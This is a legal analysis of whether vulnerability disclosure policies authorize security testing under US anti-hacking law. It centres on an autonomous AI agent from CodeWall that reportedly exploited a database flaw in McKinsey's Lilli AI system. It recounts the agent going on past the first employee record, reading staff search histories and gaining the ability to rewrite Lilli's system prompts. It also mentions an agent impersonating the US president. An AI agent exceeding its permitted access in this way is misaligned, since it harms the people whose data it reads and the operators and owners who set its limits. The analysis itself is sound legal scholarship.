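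CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01*, issued on September 2, 2020, made the advice mandatory for civilian federal agencies. It gave each agency 180 days to publish a disclosure policy and two years to bring all its internet-accessible systems into scope. An agency must promise not to recommend or pursue legal action over research it concludes was a good-faith effort to follow the policy, and must "deem that activity authorized." It may not restrict testing to vetted people or US citizens. The policy must "provide authorization to the general public", and CISA told agencies in accompanying answers that everyone who follows the policy counts as authorized.

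The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), for example, uses CISA's authorization sentence in its policy and lists well over a hundred web domains, from cdc.gov to girlshealth.gov. Anyone, including an AI agent, can read the list.

On July 15, 2026, five cybersecurity bodies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain gave private companies similar advice in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. They recommend safe harbor language making clear that the policy authorizes research under anti-hacking laws, and their sample clause closely follows CISA's template.

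None of this advice changes the statute. disclose.io's newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026), welcomed the five-agency guide but called it soft law and noted that researchers could still face prosecution under the same acts as before. The Justice Department's framework likewise disclaims creating any enforceable rights. In court, it would be useful as evidence of what a policy's words mean. If an owner copies a sentence that the department recommended for authorizing research under the CFAA, a judge has good reason to think the owner meant to authorize that research.

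### How a public text can bind its author

Consent is the simplest legal basis for reading a disclosure policy as permission, and probably the best. An owner who consents to access can't claim trespass, and nobody has to sign anything. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, words that another person reasonably understands as consent are as effective as actual consent. A policy that a reasonable reader would take as consent should therefore count, even if the company's security team pasted in a template without much thought. HackerOne turns on its Gold Standard text by default for new programs, so some owners may well have consented in words they never studied.

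The earlier court cases left it unclear whether a notice to everybody is enough to give permission. Ordinary life suggests that it is, since a shop's "open" sign gives strangers permission to enter. BOD 20-01 also supports this view, because CISA ordered agencies to authorize the general public by publishing a web page, which suggests that a web page can grant authorization. A court could still decide that breaking into a database needs more specific permission than entering a shop, but the full safe harbor does specify the permitted activity, even though it doesn't name the people who may carry it out.

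An owner can authorize testing only of systems it controls. The Justice Department's framework warns that a company that stores data with a cloud provider, perhaps on servers that also hold other customers' data, may lack the authority to let outsiders test those servers. The company's contract with the provider may settle whether it has that authority, but a tester usually cannot see the contract.

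The second route is to treat the policy as an offer that people accept by doing what it asks. The classic case is *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), in which an English company advertised £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. Louisa Carlill did both, and the court made the company pay, holding that the advertisement was an offer to the world and that she did not have to tell the company in advance that she accepted. A bug bounty fits this model well. A disclosure policy that offers no payment fits less well, but there is still an exchange, because the tester follows the rules and supplies a report in return for the owner's promise not to take legal action.

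A contract would give the tester some protection if the owner changed its mind. Under the usual American rule, an owner cannot withdraw this kind of offer from someone who has already begun the requested performance. The owner could still order the tester off its system, as Facebook did with Power, but it could not retroactively make a permitted test a trespass.

Reading the policy as a contract raises a timing problem, though. HHS states that people who click "Submit Report" indicate that they agree to its guidelines, but they click after they have finished testing. If agreement begins at the click, the testing happened before there was a contract. HackerOne warns against tying safe harbor to this kind of acceptance for that reason. It says the protection should apply by default to good-faith research, and it calls a safe harbor statement a "binding commitment." Reading the policy as consent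 avoids the problem because permission can exist before anyone responds to it.

Even without a contract, a court may enforce a promise under promissory estoppel if the promisor should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and injustice would otherwise follow. CISA evidently expects people to rely on disclosure policies. It warns agencies against removing systems from scope because people "may be relying on the system's prior inclusion" and are unlikely to notice the change. An AI agent working from a saved copy of a policy would be in that position, although its operator would have to explain why the agent had not checked the current page.

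Estoppel is weaker against a prosecutor, who made no promise, but defendants can sometimes argue that the government misled them. In *Raley v. Ohio* (1959), the Supreme Court threw out convictions of witnesses who had refused to answer questions after a state commission told them they were entitled to refuse. Someone who relied on HHS's policy could try to make a similar argument, but this wouldn't work for McKinsey's policy because McKinsey is not the government. Even for HHS, the argument is uncertain, since courts tend to ask whether the official had authority over the law in question.

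A related principle, fair notice, requires a criminal law to be clear enough for ordinary people to know what it forbids. A tester who read on the owner's own site that the testing was "authorized" under the CFAA was assured that the law allowed it. Lenity does little to resolve doubts about what the owner meant, but contract law has a rule for them. If other methods of interpretation fail, courts generally read an ambiguous text against the party that wrote it. Here that party is the owner, who could easily have made the policy clearer.

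### Whether software can accept for its operator

The contract argument is also weaker if only the AI agent has read the policy, because a person normally has to know of an offer to accept it. CodeWall has not said that anyone checked what McKinsey's policy allowed. The consent argument is less affected, because permission to enter does not usually depend on the visitor having accepted it.

American law has allowed automated systems to form contracts for a quarter of a century. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a computer program or other automated means that acts without a person's review. This differs from a legal agent, who is a person acting for another. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed"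 what they did, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Similarly, under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, courts cannot deny a contract legal effect merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound."

UETA's drafters had ordering systems in mind, but their official comments mention the possibility that artificial intelligence would let programs act autonomously, and leave room for courts to read the definition of "electronic agent" accordingly. An AI agent that finds a policy, compares its target with the scope and files a report through a web form easily fits that definition. An agent that silently reads a static page and starts testing is a harder case, because section 14 refers to an interaction and the page has not responded to anything. Submitting the web form at the end is more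 plausibly an interaction. UETA also applies only if both parties have agreed to deal electronically, but courts can infer agreement from context, and publishing a policy and taking reports online is strong evidence that the owner agreed.

These statutes remove the objection that no human was present at the moment of agreement. They do not prove that an agreement exists, and section 14 leaves the contract's terms to ordinary law. They also work against the operator, who can hardly claim the benefit of a policy because its software accepted the terms and then deny responsibility when the software breaks them. If CodeWall's agent accepted McKinsey's conditions on CodeWall's behalf, then any file the agent opened in violation of them was a breach by CodeWall.

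### Whether "researcher" includes someone who sends an agent

The obvious objection is that these texts were written for people. They address "you", "hackers" and "researchers", which implies a reader with motives and judgment. CISA judges good faith partly by whether a person acted without malicious motive. A company that welcomed a few hundred curious people may not have meant to welcome software that can test thousands of companies at once.

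The best reply is that the permission goes to the operator, a person or company, and that the AI agent is the operator's tool. BOD 20-01 defines a "reporter" as the "individual or organization" that discloses a flaw, so a reporter need not be one person working alone. Security researchers were also using automated tools long before AI agents. The Justice Department's framework discusses scanning tools and password-cracking software, and advises owners to name and forbid in the policy any particular tools known to harm their systems. An owner who followed that advice and left AI agents off the list has at least not excluded them. The five-agency guide goes further by recommending rules broad enough for methods that "mimic real-world threat actor behavior", and real attackers now use AI agents.

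Owners have also begun to publish information for machines. The guide recommends security.txt, a machine-readable file that gives contact details and can link to the disclosure policy. An owner who publishes one should expect software to read it. However, the technical standard for the file warns researchers not to assume that its presence grants permission to test, so the agent still has to follow the link and read the policy.

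Even given these replies, an agent may be harder than a person to reach in time, and the standard texts rely on conversation. HackerOne and CISA tell testers to get in touch when they are unsure, as does *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Reporters* from CERT/CC, a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University. During Hack the Pentagon, well-meaning researchers who had found a credential sometimes wanted to use it to move deeper into the network. Katie Moussouris, who advised the program for HackerOne, recalls talking them out of it and says that nobody was sued or arrested. An AI agent running with no human in the loop might take the next ten steps before anyone could intervene, so operators have reason to make their agents pause and ask at such points. But a person with a fast script can cause the same trouble, so this risk isn't a good reason to say that using an agent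 forfeits permission from the start.

HackerOne launched its newer safe harbor on January 20, 2026, to protect people who test AI systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). It applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. It could cover a researcher who types trick questions into a bank's chatbot by hand, but not an AI agent that probes the same bank's ordinary payment page. The agent's operator would have to rely on the Gold Standard text or the bank's own wording.

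An agent could easily get this wrong. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* defines the protected research as "accessing or using an AI system for the purposes of good-faith testing." The surrounding sentences make clear that the AI system is the thing being tested, but the definition alone could also describe CodeWall using its agent to test anybody. Companies have to opt in to this safe harbor, and HackerOne says that adopting it does not change which systems are in scope.

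Legislators have not set a rule for AI-assisted testing either. In *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), disclose.io found that the ten state bills it reviewed on advanced AI regulate developers and that none contains a safe harbor for AI-assisted security research.

In the Lilli case, AI was both the tester and the target, because CodeWall used an AI agent to test McKinsey's AI system. If McKinsey's program included the AI safe harbor and had Lilli in scope, CodeWall could argue that exposed system prompts are a flaw in an AI system and that the safe harbor covers finding them. A human tester working by hand could make the same argument.

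## The case that most policies permit much less

The argument for permission is strongest when an owner has adopted the full standard wording, and most owners have not. Many disclosure policies only tell people where to send a report. Others promise not to sue, and some invite reports but forbid hacking. An AI agent that treats any policy as permission to test will therefore often be wrong.

### How the largest American companies score

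disclose.io grades disclosure policies on a ladder with five levels above zero. According to *The disclose.io Maturity Model*, a company reaches Level 3 by promising not to pursue legal action, which makes it safe to report a flaw but leaves testing "a different question". Only at Level 4, full safe harbor, does the owner explicitly authorize testing and exempt it from anti-hacking laws.

In June 2026 a survey graded the Fortune 100, the hundred largest US companies by revenue, on this scale. The first set of grades is dated June 20, and a revised set is dated June 21.

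| Level | What the company offers | Companies, June 20 | Companies, June 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | No policy and no usable contact | 46 | 28 |
| 1 | A way to make contact, but no policy | 29 | 12 |
| 2 | A published policy without legal protection | 18 | 26 |
| 3 | A promise not to take legal action | 6 | 25 |
| 4 | Authorization to test, with legal exemptions | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | Level 4 plus a timeline for disclosure | 0 | 0 |

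The survey's main finding on June 20 was that one company, Procter & Gamble, had reached full safe harbor. The survey had looked for each company's reporting channels in security.txt files, disclose.io's directory and the main bug bounty platforms, but it had graded only 22 companies from the text of their own policies. For the others, it used the directory's classification or gave a low grade because it had found only a contact address or nothing. The June 21 version, which drew on many more policies, replaced that finding and changed 49 of the 100 grades, 44 of them upward. General Motors, which explicitly calls testing "authorized" under the CFAA, went from Level 0 to Level 4.

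The revised grades also contain errors. The entry for the American insurer Nationwide quotes the policy of a British building society with the same name. The grader's notes place Lockheed Martin at Level 5, but its listed grade is Level 3. Still, the overall picture is probably about right, because a separate manual count is close to it. That count, in this week in security's *Dozens of America's largest companies have no simple way to report*, found that 65% of the Fortune 100 had some kind of disclosure policy or bounty and 30% had no clear way to report a flaw. In the revised grades, those figures are 60% and 28%.

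The scale is also stricter than the CFAA question calls for. Level 4 requires exemptions from several laws, so a company that calls compliant testing "authorized conduct" can stay at Level 3, as Ford, Wells Fargo and UPS do. Counting companies like these, about 18 of the 60 that publish a policy authorize at least some testing. That is far better for testers than one company in a hundred, but roughly 70% of the policies still lack a clear grant of permission.

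Smaller organizations don't seem to do much better. pwnkit's *2026-05-06 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026), by the maker of an AI testing agent, found that 171 of 590 HackerOne programs (29%) had adopted the Gold Standard safe harbor. Some of the rest may authorize testing in their own words, which the audit did not count.

### What the companies actually wrote

Procter & Gamble considers research under its policy "authorized concerning any applicable anti-hacking laws" and waives conflicting terms of service. Boeing's policy, which is almost as permissive, treats activities consistent with it as "authorized access under anti-hacking laws" and also waives conflicting terms.

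Walmart promises only that it will not sue people who discover and report flaws under its policy, and that it will not close their accounts. Capital One also agrees not to pursue legal action, but reserves all its rights against anyone who breaks its guidelines. Neither company calls the testing authorized. A tester might argue that Walmart's promise not to sue people who "discover" flaws implies consent to look for them, and a sympathetic judge could agree.

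BCG's current terms rule out that argument. The firm promises not to sue or go to the police over "accessing our systems without authorization" in order to identify a flaw, so it still describes the access it forgives as unauthorized. CodeWall cited BCG's guidelines when it broke into the firm's data warehouse. Unless the terms were different then, they contradict Price's theory that following a disclosure policy "counts as explicit authorization."

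UnitedHealth and the drug distributor McKesson go further and forbid testing. UnitedHealth prohibits hacking, penetration testing and active vulnerability scanning, and McKesson tells people not to "hack, penetrate, or attempt to gain access" to its systems or data. Both companies still want reports, presumably from a patient or pharmacist who notices another person's records on the screen. This is a long-standing and common use of a disclosure policy. A slide in *When a Hacker Comes Knocking* (2023), from the PCI Security Standards Council, which sets security rules for payment cards, lists "often no authorization to test for vulnerabilities" among the features of such policies.

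The same slide lists a broader scope of assets as another feature, and the combination could easily mislead software. Citigroup runs a program on Bugcrowd, a competitor of HackerOne, whose scope is any asset that Citigroup owns. The program's text warns readers not to take it as encouragement or permission to hack. An AI agent that checked only whether its target was in scope would conclude that it was allowed to attack anything Citigroup owns.

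Some policies include conditions that could undo the authorization they grant. The consulting firm AlixPartners considers good-faith research under its policy to be authorized, "provided you do not violate any applicable laws". But whether the tester violates the CFAA depends on whether AlixPartners authorized the access, so the condition is circular. A court would probably read it as referring to other laws, since otherwise the authorization would have no effect, but an operator would rather not need that ruling.

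Other promises come from the wrong party or depend on a later judgment. The insurer Travelers uses a program run by the security company Synack, and in the graded text, Synack promises not to bring a private action. That promise does not stop Travelers from suing. Disney will not bring claims if it concludes, "in our sole discretion", that the tester complied, but a tester cannot know beforehand what Disney will conclude.

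This weakens Price's rule of picking targets that had public disclosure guidelines. In the Fortune 100, the rule would select around 60 companies, of which about 18 authorize testing and at least two prohibit it. The contract rule that unclear terms are read against the party that wrote them might protect a tester from AlixPartners's circular clause, but not from a clear term like "do not hack".

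### What no policy can give

Even Procter & Gamble can authorize access only to what it controls, and large companies' systems contain a lot of other companies' software and data. The disclosure policy of the MCC, a US aid agency, forbids testing third-party services that link to its systems and directs reports of flaws in vendors' systems to the vendors. Google's bounty program does not authorize testing of applications that customers run on Google Cloud, even though Google owns the machines. GitHub states that it "cannot authorize out-of-scope testing in the name of third parties". But before it passes even an anonymous version of a report to an affected company, it gets that company's written commitment not to take legal action.

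An agent inside Lilli could quickly reach this limit. CodeWall reports finding 1.1 million files and 217,000 agent messages that passed through outside AI services, including more than 266,000 document stores at OpenAI. If the agent only read records of these in McKinsey's database, it stayed on McKinsey's property, but if it used what it found to query OpenAI's servers, it also needed OpenAI's permission. It is unclear from CodeWall's account which happened. The people whose information was in those files may also have moral claims that McKinsey could not waive.

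Many owners, including MCC, promise that if a third party sues the tester, they will make it known that the tester followed the policy. Such a statement is useful evidence for the defense, but the promise does not prevent the suit or oblige the owner to pay for a lawyer.

An owner's promise not to pursue testers does not bind prosecutors, and even when the owner used the word "authorized", a prosecutor can argue that the tester went beyond the policy. Foreign law adds to the risk. Capital One requires testers to obey the laws of any country where its data resides, where the traffic is routed or where the researcher works. An operator can look up where the data resides and where the researcher works, but will rarely know the traffic's route.

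### McKinsey's break-in under a stricter policy

Whether CodeWall stayed within McKinsey's permission depends on the policy McKinsey published on HackerOne. No readable copy of that policy could be found, and CodeWall, The Stack and Kiledjian all refer to it without quoting its scope or conditions. Kiledjian argues that a disclosure policy is "not blanket authorization to enumerate a production database", which is right as a general warning but does not show that McKinsey's policy prohibited enumerating one.

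The next best option is to check the same acts against a policy whose text is available. MCC's is a reasonable choice because it sets precise limits on how far a tester may go and follows the federal template, which makes it more welcoming than most corporate policies.

If McKinsey's list resembled MCC's, Lilli would be in scope if it ran on a subdomain of a listed site and out of scope otherwise. If it was out of scope, the analysis ends there, apart from any argument about an honest mistake. Suppose it was in scope.

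The agent began by reading Lilli's public technical documentation, which described more than 200 addresses where software could send requests, and found 22 that needed no login. MCC's terms would allow this because they prohibit tests that could overload or disrupt a system but do not ban automated tools.

Next, the agent noticed that the names of data fields in its requests came back unchanged in the database's error messages, so text from outside was probably going straight into a database command. It then made fifteen attempts, learning a little from each error, until live data came back. MCC lets testers use an exploit only as far as necessary to confirm a flaw. The error messages were a strong hint but not proof, so the fifteen attempts are defensible, and a careful human tester might have done much the same.

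The permission ends when the first real employee identifier appears. MCC requires testers to stop and notify it immediately when they discover either a vulnerability or exposed nonpublic data, and by then the agent had found both. CodeWall quotes its agent's reasoning at this point as "WOW!", followed by "This is devastating" when the full scale became clear. The agent must have kept going to learn this. It also combined the database flaw with a second flaw to read individual employees' search histories, which it could have done only after finding the first. By the end of the day CodeWall had documented 27 findings.

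CodeWall's "verification-only" standard included measuring each flaw's impact, but MCC's policy has no provision for that. Companies often want to know the impact because it helps them decide how urgently to act, and a bare report of an odd error message is easy to ignore. Still, it is safer to report the flaw and let the owner either measure the impact or invite the tester to continue.

CodeWall's best remaining argument is that MCC's policy, like the federal template, protects a good-faith effort to comply. One overstep might not cancel the authorization for everything before it, or even for the overstep itself. But CodeWall would need to show that it had given the agent the duty to stop, or a similar rule, and that the agent had misapplied it. The agent reportedly decided to stop trying to open files, which is some evidence of restraint, though it did so after much of the reading.

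CodeWall came closer to meeting MCC's terms after it found the flaw. It emailed McKinsey the next day, which is slightly later than the "immediately" MCC asks for, but not seriously so. MCC allows publication 90 days after it acknowledges a report or once it gives notice that it has fixed the flaw, whichever comes first. McKinsey closed the open access points on March 2, and CodeWall published a week later, on a date McKinsey had agreed to. Kiledjian criticizes the nine days between discovery and publication as too short for a full forensic review or for checking whether someone else had already used the flaw. That is a fair point about good practice, but MCC's terms would not have required a longer wait. MCC also tells testers to purge any nonpublic data after reporting, and CodeWall's post does not mention deleting anything.

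Kiledjian's other main criticism could help CodeWall legally. He doubts that the agent could have obtained everything described in two hours and fifteen attempts, and suggests that some of the totals may be counts inferred from the database's metadata. If so, the agent opened far fewer records than the blog post implies, and the overstep was smaller. CodeWall has a commercial reason to make the break-in sound large, even though a smaller one would be easier to defend legally.

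The result would be worse under BCG's terms. BCG also requires testers to stop as soon as they find a flaw, but it withdraws the safe harbor from any activity that breaks this rule, with no allowance for good-faith mistakes. Participants also represent that they have never accessed personal data of BCG's customers or users. CodeWall could hardly have truthfully said the same about McKinsey's users, because it had read employees' search histories.

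On these facts, CodeWall's agent plausibly had permission at the start and lost it when it reached the first employee record. McKinsey's policy would have to be noticeably looser than either of these to cover the whole run. It may have been, since some companies let testers demonstrate impact, but CodeWall is relying on the policy and could quote the sentence that permits the rest of the run, if there is one.

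### Whether McKinsey's cooperation makes up for it

CodeWall also argues that McKinsey did not act as if it had been wronged. Price told The Stack that McKinsey's team was "very amenable and professional", and he cited the team's edits to the blog post as evidence that CodeWall had acted properly.

Later approval normally can't make unauthorized access authorized. Liability under the CFAA depends on whether the person had authorization at the time of the access, and on February 28 nobody at McKinsey knew that the agent was there. Agency law does let an organization ratify some acts, which then count as if it had authorized them from the start. But ratification generally requires that the person acted, or claimed to act, on the organization's behalf, and CodeWall was doing its own research and looking for customers. A victim's forgiveness usually isn't a defense to a crime either, although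 a prosecutor might not want a case in which the victim had helped edit the suspect's account of the incident.

McKinsey could give up its own right to sue, for example by signing a release or by granting the safe harbor that Price requested. Price did not tell The Stack whether McKinsey had done so. Proofreading a blog post does not give up that right, since a company that learns that strangers have read its database has good reason to be polite to them and correct their draft, whether or not it thinks they broke the law.

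The cooperation is some evidence of what the policy meant. Courts in contract disputes often interpret unclear terms by looking at how the parties behaved, and a company that thought its policy excluded Lilli might have said so in its first reply. However, McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), published two days after CodeWall's post, does not mention a disclosure program. If McKinsey thought its program had worked as intended, saying so would have reflected well on the company. The omission is weak evidence, though, because lawyers tend to cut anything unnecessary from such statements.

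### Bans on scanners and rules for AI tools

Owners were restricting automated testing well before AI agents, mostly because scanners can overload a website and bury its security team in worthless reports. Pfizer, for example, promises not to take legal action over research that follows its policy, but tells testers not to perform "automated scanning or testing".

pwnkit's audit gives a rough idea of how common such rules are on HackerOne. It searched the text of each program's policy for words such as "automated", "scanner" and "fuzz", along with nearby words that prohibit or permit. It classed 131 of the 590 programs (22%) as banning automation and 198 (34%) as discouraging it, for example by limiting how fast a tool may send requests. Another 259 (44%) did not mention it. Only two programs explicitly allowed it.

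Word searches can misclassify policies, since a company that asks people not to paste in a scanner's output may be objecting to lazy reports rather than to the tool. pwnkit also sells to people who want to run such agents and has kept the underlying data private, so nobody else can easily check the totals. But it found almost no programs open to automation, even though its commercial interest would favor finding more.

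A policy that bans "automated testing" covers AI agents, since automated testing is what they do. If a policy bans only "scanners", an operator could argue with some merit that an agent isn't one, because the ban is usually meant to limit traffic. CodeWall's agent made fifteen careful attempts at one flaw, where a scanner might have sent thousands of routine requests, and by CodeWall's account a popular scanner missed the flaw.

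HackerOne has since made rules specifically for AI tools. According to pwnkit, the May 2026 revision of HackerOne's code of conduct gives organizations that run automation on the platform a separate status, "Commercial Community Member", and requires them to identify reports that an agent generated. Misuse includes invented web addresses, missing proof, out-of-scope reports and excessive traffic. The first offense brings a final warning, the second a 12-month suspension and the third a permanent ban. Breaking an individual program's ban on automated tools violates the code even if the finding is good. pwnkit's page is dated five days before the revision, so the details may differ from the final text.

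pwnkit concludes that silence about automation is not consent. That is too simple. A company that adopts the Gold Standard text has already authorized good-faith research, and it doesn't need to approve each tool separately. HackerOne's new status also implies that AI agents may take part. A silent program with no authorization wording is different, because there the agent has no general permission to fall back on.

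HackerOne lets software download each program's scope as structured data. The audit also found that for 23 of the 292 programs that paid bounties, the download contained no usable targets, and the real scope appeared only in the written policy. An agent trying to follow the rules would skip those programs if it relied on the download. If it guessed from the written policy, it might test the wrong system, and it would have difficulty defending that mistake as a misread list entry.

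AI companies that use their own models to find flaws have had to decide what permission they need. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, and closed-source software only where Anthropic "has obtained appropriate authorization to conduct security research". The distinction makes legal sense because anyone can download open-source code and attack a copy on their own computer without accessing anyone else's, while testing a company's private service usually means entering the company's machines.

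Anthropic does not define "appropriate authorization" in that document. The word "obtained" suggests asking someone for permission, but a full safe harbor might also count. Under Anthropic's rules, a human researcher generally reviews and confirms each finding before the company reports it, and reports that came from AI are labeled. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, Anthropic aims to publish details of serious flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or when a patch is released, if that is sooner. Its previous deadline was 90 days.

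OpenAI's *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy* sometimes allows it to share a flaw with outside bodies such as CISA, or with the public, without the vendor's consent. A tester working under McGraw Hill's policy would lose the safe harbor by doing that. An AI company's disclosure rules therefore can't replace the system owner's, and neither company's rules permit a customer to use its model to access a stranger's server.

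## Prosecutors' promises and safe harbors written into law

An owner's policy gives a tester only the protection the owner chose to offer, and most large companies offer little. Some lawyers and researchers therefore want the state to protect testers under one set of conditions that would apply to every company's systems.

Etcovitch and van der Merwe (2018), in *Coming in from the Cold*, propose a statute that would protect researchers from both CFAA and DMCA claims. They object that company policies such as Netflix's and Facebook's leave researchers no bargaining power over when to publish. Under the statute, a researcher would first tell the company about a flaw and wait for a period the two sides negotiate, and could then publish whether or not the company had fixed it. The proposal covers only academics, whose careers depend on publishing, so it would not have covered CodeWall.

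Legal risk seems to keep security researchers from useful work. *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* (Pisaniello, Park and Thomas, 2026) reports interviews with dozens of American and British researchers. Some had abandoned projects. Others had "stockpiled" flaws they were afraid to report, and a stranger offered one of them a large sum for the collection. Interviews can't show how common such cases are. But an unreported flaw endangers a company's customers as well as the company, which is the best reason not to let the company alone decide whether to authorize research.

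The main drawback is that owners lose some control over their own machines. A hospital may have good reasons to refuse testing on equipment that keeps patients alive, and it has more to fear from software that can probe thousands of systems than from one curious student.

### What federal prosecutors have promised

In the United States, the closest thing to general protection is a set of instructions to federal prosecutors, the CFAA chapter of the Department of Justice's Justice Manual (*9-48.000*). The Department announced the current policy on May 19, 2022, and said it was the first to direct prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. In May 2026, the published text still carried the 2022 date. Executive Order 14409 made CFAA cases involving AI a priority in June 2026, so an operator would be wise to check the manual again before relying on it.

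Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's Cybersecurity Unit, explained how the policy came about in a keynote at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference, in August 2026. According to disclose.io's write-up, *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers*, he began his account in 2012 with the felony prosecution of Aaron Swartz, an activist who had downloaded academic articles in bulk. Early meetings between researchers and prosecutors left people feeling heard but changed nothing. Progress came through months of weekly phone calls about what separates research from crime.

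Bailey also repeated the department's claim that it had "never been interested" in prosecuting good-faith research. If that is true, the policy mostly put existing practice in writing. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* also finds it unclear how much the policy changed. Writing it down was still useful to testers, because they can't see how prosecutors normally use their discretion.

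The manual sets conditions for the two main kinds of CFAA charge. Prosecutors may charge access "without authorization" only if nobody with the power to authorize the defendant had done so "under any circumstances." They may charge someone with exceeding authorized access only if code or configuration divided the computer into areas and the defendant entered one that was unconditionally off limits to them. In both cases, the defendant must have known the facts that made the access unauthorized, and the prosecution must serve the department's goals.

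The department will also no longer bring an exceeding-access case on the theory that someone's permission ended automatically when they broke a condition in a written document, a change that matters a good deal for disclosure policies. Its examples mostly involve violations of terms of service, such as opening a fictional account on a housing website. An owner can still revoke permission expressly, with a letter that the defendant receives and understands, as Facebook did with Power.

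For federal prosecutors at least, this partly answers a question that *Van Buren* left open. Suppose McKinsey's policy authorized testing of Lilli but, like MCC's, told testers to stop at the first nonpublic record, and CodeWall's agent kept reading. A civil court might well hold that the permission had ended. A federal prosecutor would have trouble charging access without authorization, because McKinsey had authorized CodeWall to enter Lilli under some circumstances. The prosecutor also could not charge CodeWall with exceeding authorized access by arguing that the stop rule had automatically ended the permission.

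The prosecutor could better argue that the policy had never opened employees' records to anyone. The manual gives the example of a user who may open only their own account on a shared service but opens someone else's, and the agent's reading of individual search histories looks similar. The department also lets prosecutors rely on a written policy that completely prohibits access to particular files or databases. An exclusion in a policy's scope therefore helps a prosecutor more than a rule about when to stop.

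These limits give CodeWall little help if Lilli was out of scope or if McKinsey had promised only not to sue. The department also would not accept that the missing login made the database public. In its comment on the policy, it observes that technology often "permits" illegal access despite the defenders' efforts. CodeWall would then have to rely on the instruction about good-faith research.

### Whether an operator acted in good faith

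A prosecutor should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. To qualify, the tester must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, and must work in a manner designed to avoid any harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make the class of devices or online services the computer belongs to, or its users, safer.

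The department adapted this definition from the U.S. Copyright Office's *2021 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*, which concerned an exemption from the DMCA. The Copyright Office's version calls for an "environment" designed to avoid harm, which suits someone taking apart a voting machine in a laboratory. The department changed "environment" to "manner" and added online services. A tester can't turn somebody else's live database into a safe environment, so very little testing over the internet would qualify under the original wording.

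Researchers have objected to the word "solely" for years. In the 2021 copyright proceeding, they asked the U.S. Copyright Office to remove it, and HackerOne cited its survey of 3,150 hackers, whose reasons for hacking included "to show off." The office kept the word because it saw no specific evidence that the word deterred legitimate research. It explained that the restriction does not exclude teaching or scholarship based on the research, since both normally follow from research.

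By the same reasoning, publishing a finding afterward should not disqualify a tester. Publicity is a bigger problem if it influenced how the tester sought access. Price asked a model for high-profile organizations with disclosure guidelines, and a company's fame predicts how much attention a break-in will get better than it predicts how badly the company needs testing. He could reply that a flaw at a famous consulting firm exposes unusually sensitive information. Both motives are plausible, but the instruction to decline prosecution applies only if "available evidence shows" good faith, so the doubt could hurt CodeWall.

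The manual's test is the defendant's intent, so the goal the operator gave the agent matters more than the fact that the agent suggested McKinsey. An operator who tells an agent to find and report flaws in systems whose owners allow testing has a research purpose before either of them knows which systems those will be. An operator might instead ask an agent to find new customers, and the agent might break into a company's server to write a more persuasive pitch. That operator may not have intended any break-in, but they can't call it research just because the pitch included a bug report.

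The phrase "designed to avoid any harm" is harder to apply when no person chose the method. A human tester designs a test by deciding on each step. CodeWall says no human was in the loop at McKinsey, so any design had to be in the limits set on the agent beforehand. An operator can block commands that change or delete data, cap the number of requests, and require a person's approval before the agent uses a password it has found. If the agent cannot remove these limits, they may be more reliable than a human tester's self-control.

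An instruction to be careful is much weaker. In the Jack & Jill test, Price's agent surprised him by posing as the US president. An operator who has seen that knows the agent may try things nobody suggested, and has to design later tests accordingly. Bailey made a similar point when an audience member asked about agents that drift from their operator's purpose. He argued that there was a prompt somewhere, and that people can be held accountable when they know how a model behaves and keep using it that way.

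Because the definition depends on how the research was designed, neither a single accident nor a harmless result settles whether it was done in good faith. CodeWall's agent was able to rewrite Lilli's system prompts but apparently changed nothing. If Price had blocked changes beforehand, the block would be good evidence of his good faith, but if the agent simply never tried to change anything, the lack of harm was luck.

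CodeWall does best on how it used the results. It reported the flaw promptly, which let McKinsey fix it before the blog post appeared. However, it also used the response to that post to pick BCG as its next target. Testing similar companies one after another could make the whole industry safer, but it is also effective marketing for CodeWall.

The manual warns that some people will call their work "research" when it is not in good faith, and gives the example of looking for flaws in order to extort the owner. A tester who sends a full report and then offers paid services is only selling, but one who withholds the details until the company pays is at least close to extortion. An agent that writes its own emails could make such a demand without its operator noticing.

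All of this leaves prosecutors much room for judgment. In 2022 a Justice Department official said the government had more work to do in defining good faith, SC Magazine reported. HackerOne has since pressed the department for more guidance, according to CyberScoop. An operator can best prepare by keeping records of the prompt, the permitted systems and the agent's technical limits, along with a full log, because the "available evidence" will otherwise consist mostly of the victim's records.

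### Who can ignore the promise

Even an operator who meets every part of the definition cannot enforce the policy, because the Department of Justice states that it creates no right or benefit that anyone can rely on in a case against the United States. A judge would therefore not dismiss a charge merely because prosecutors had ignored the policy. The main check is inside the department, where prosecutors must consult the computer crime section before charging a CFAA case and need approval from the Deputy Attorney General's office to bring an exceeding-access charge if that section recommends against it.

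The department can also change the policy. The usual limitation period for federal crimes is five years, so a later administration could in principle bring charges over a test conducted under a more lenient policy. The defendant might argue that the government had misled them, but the disclaimer would make that argument difficult. Researchers who spoke to Pisaniello and colleagues doubted that recent improvements would last, because many depend on informal decisions or nonbinding guidance.

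Even under the present policy, some general charging factors could count against AI agents. Under those factors, prosecutors should consider whether a case calls for more deterrence because it involves a new area of crime or a "novel or sophisticated technique." The policy also concerns only charges, so the FBI could still investigate an operator and seize their computers while it works out whether the intrusion was research.

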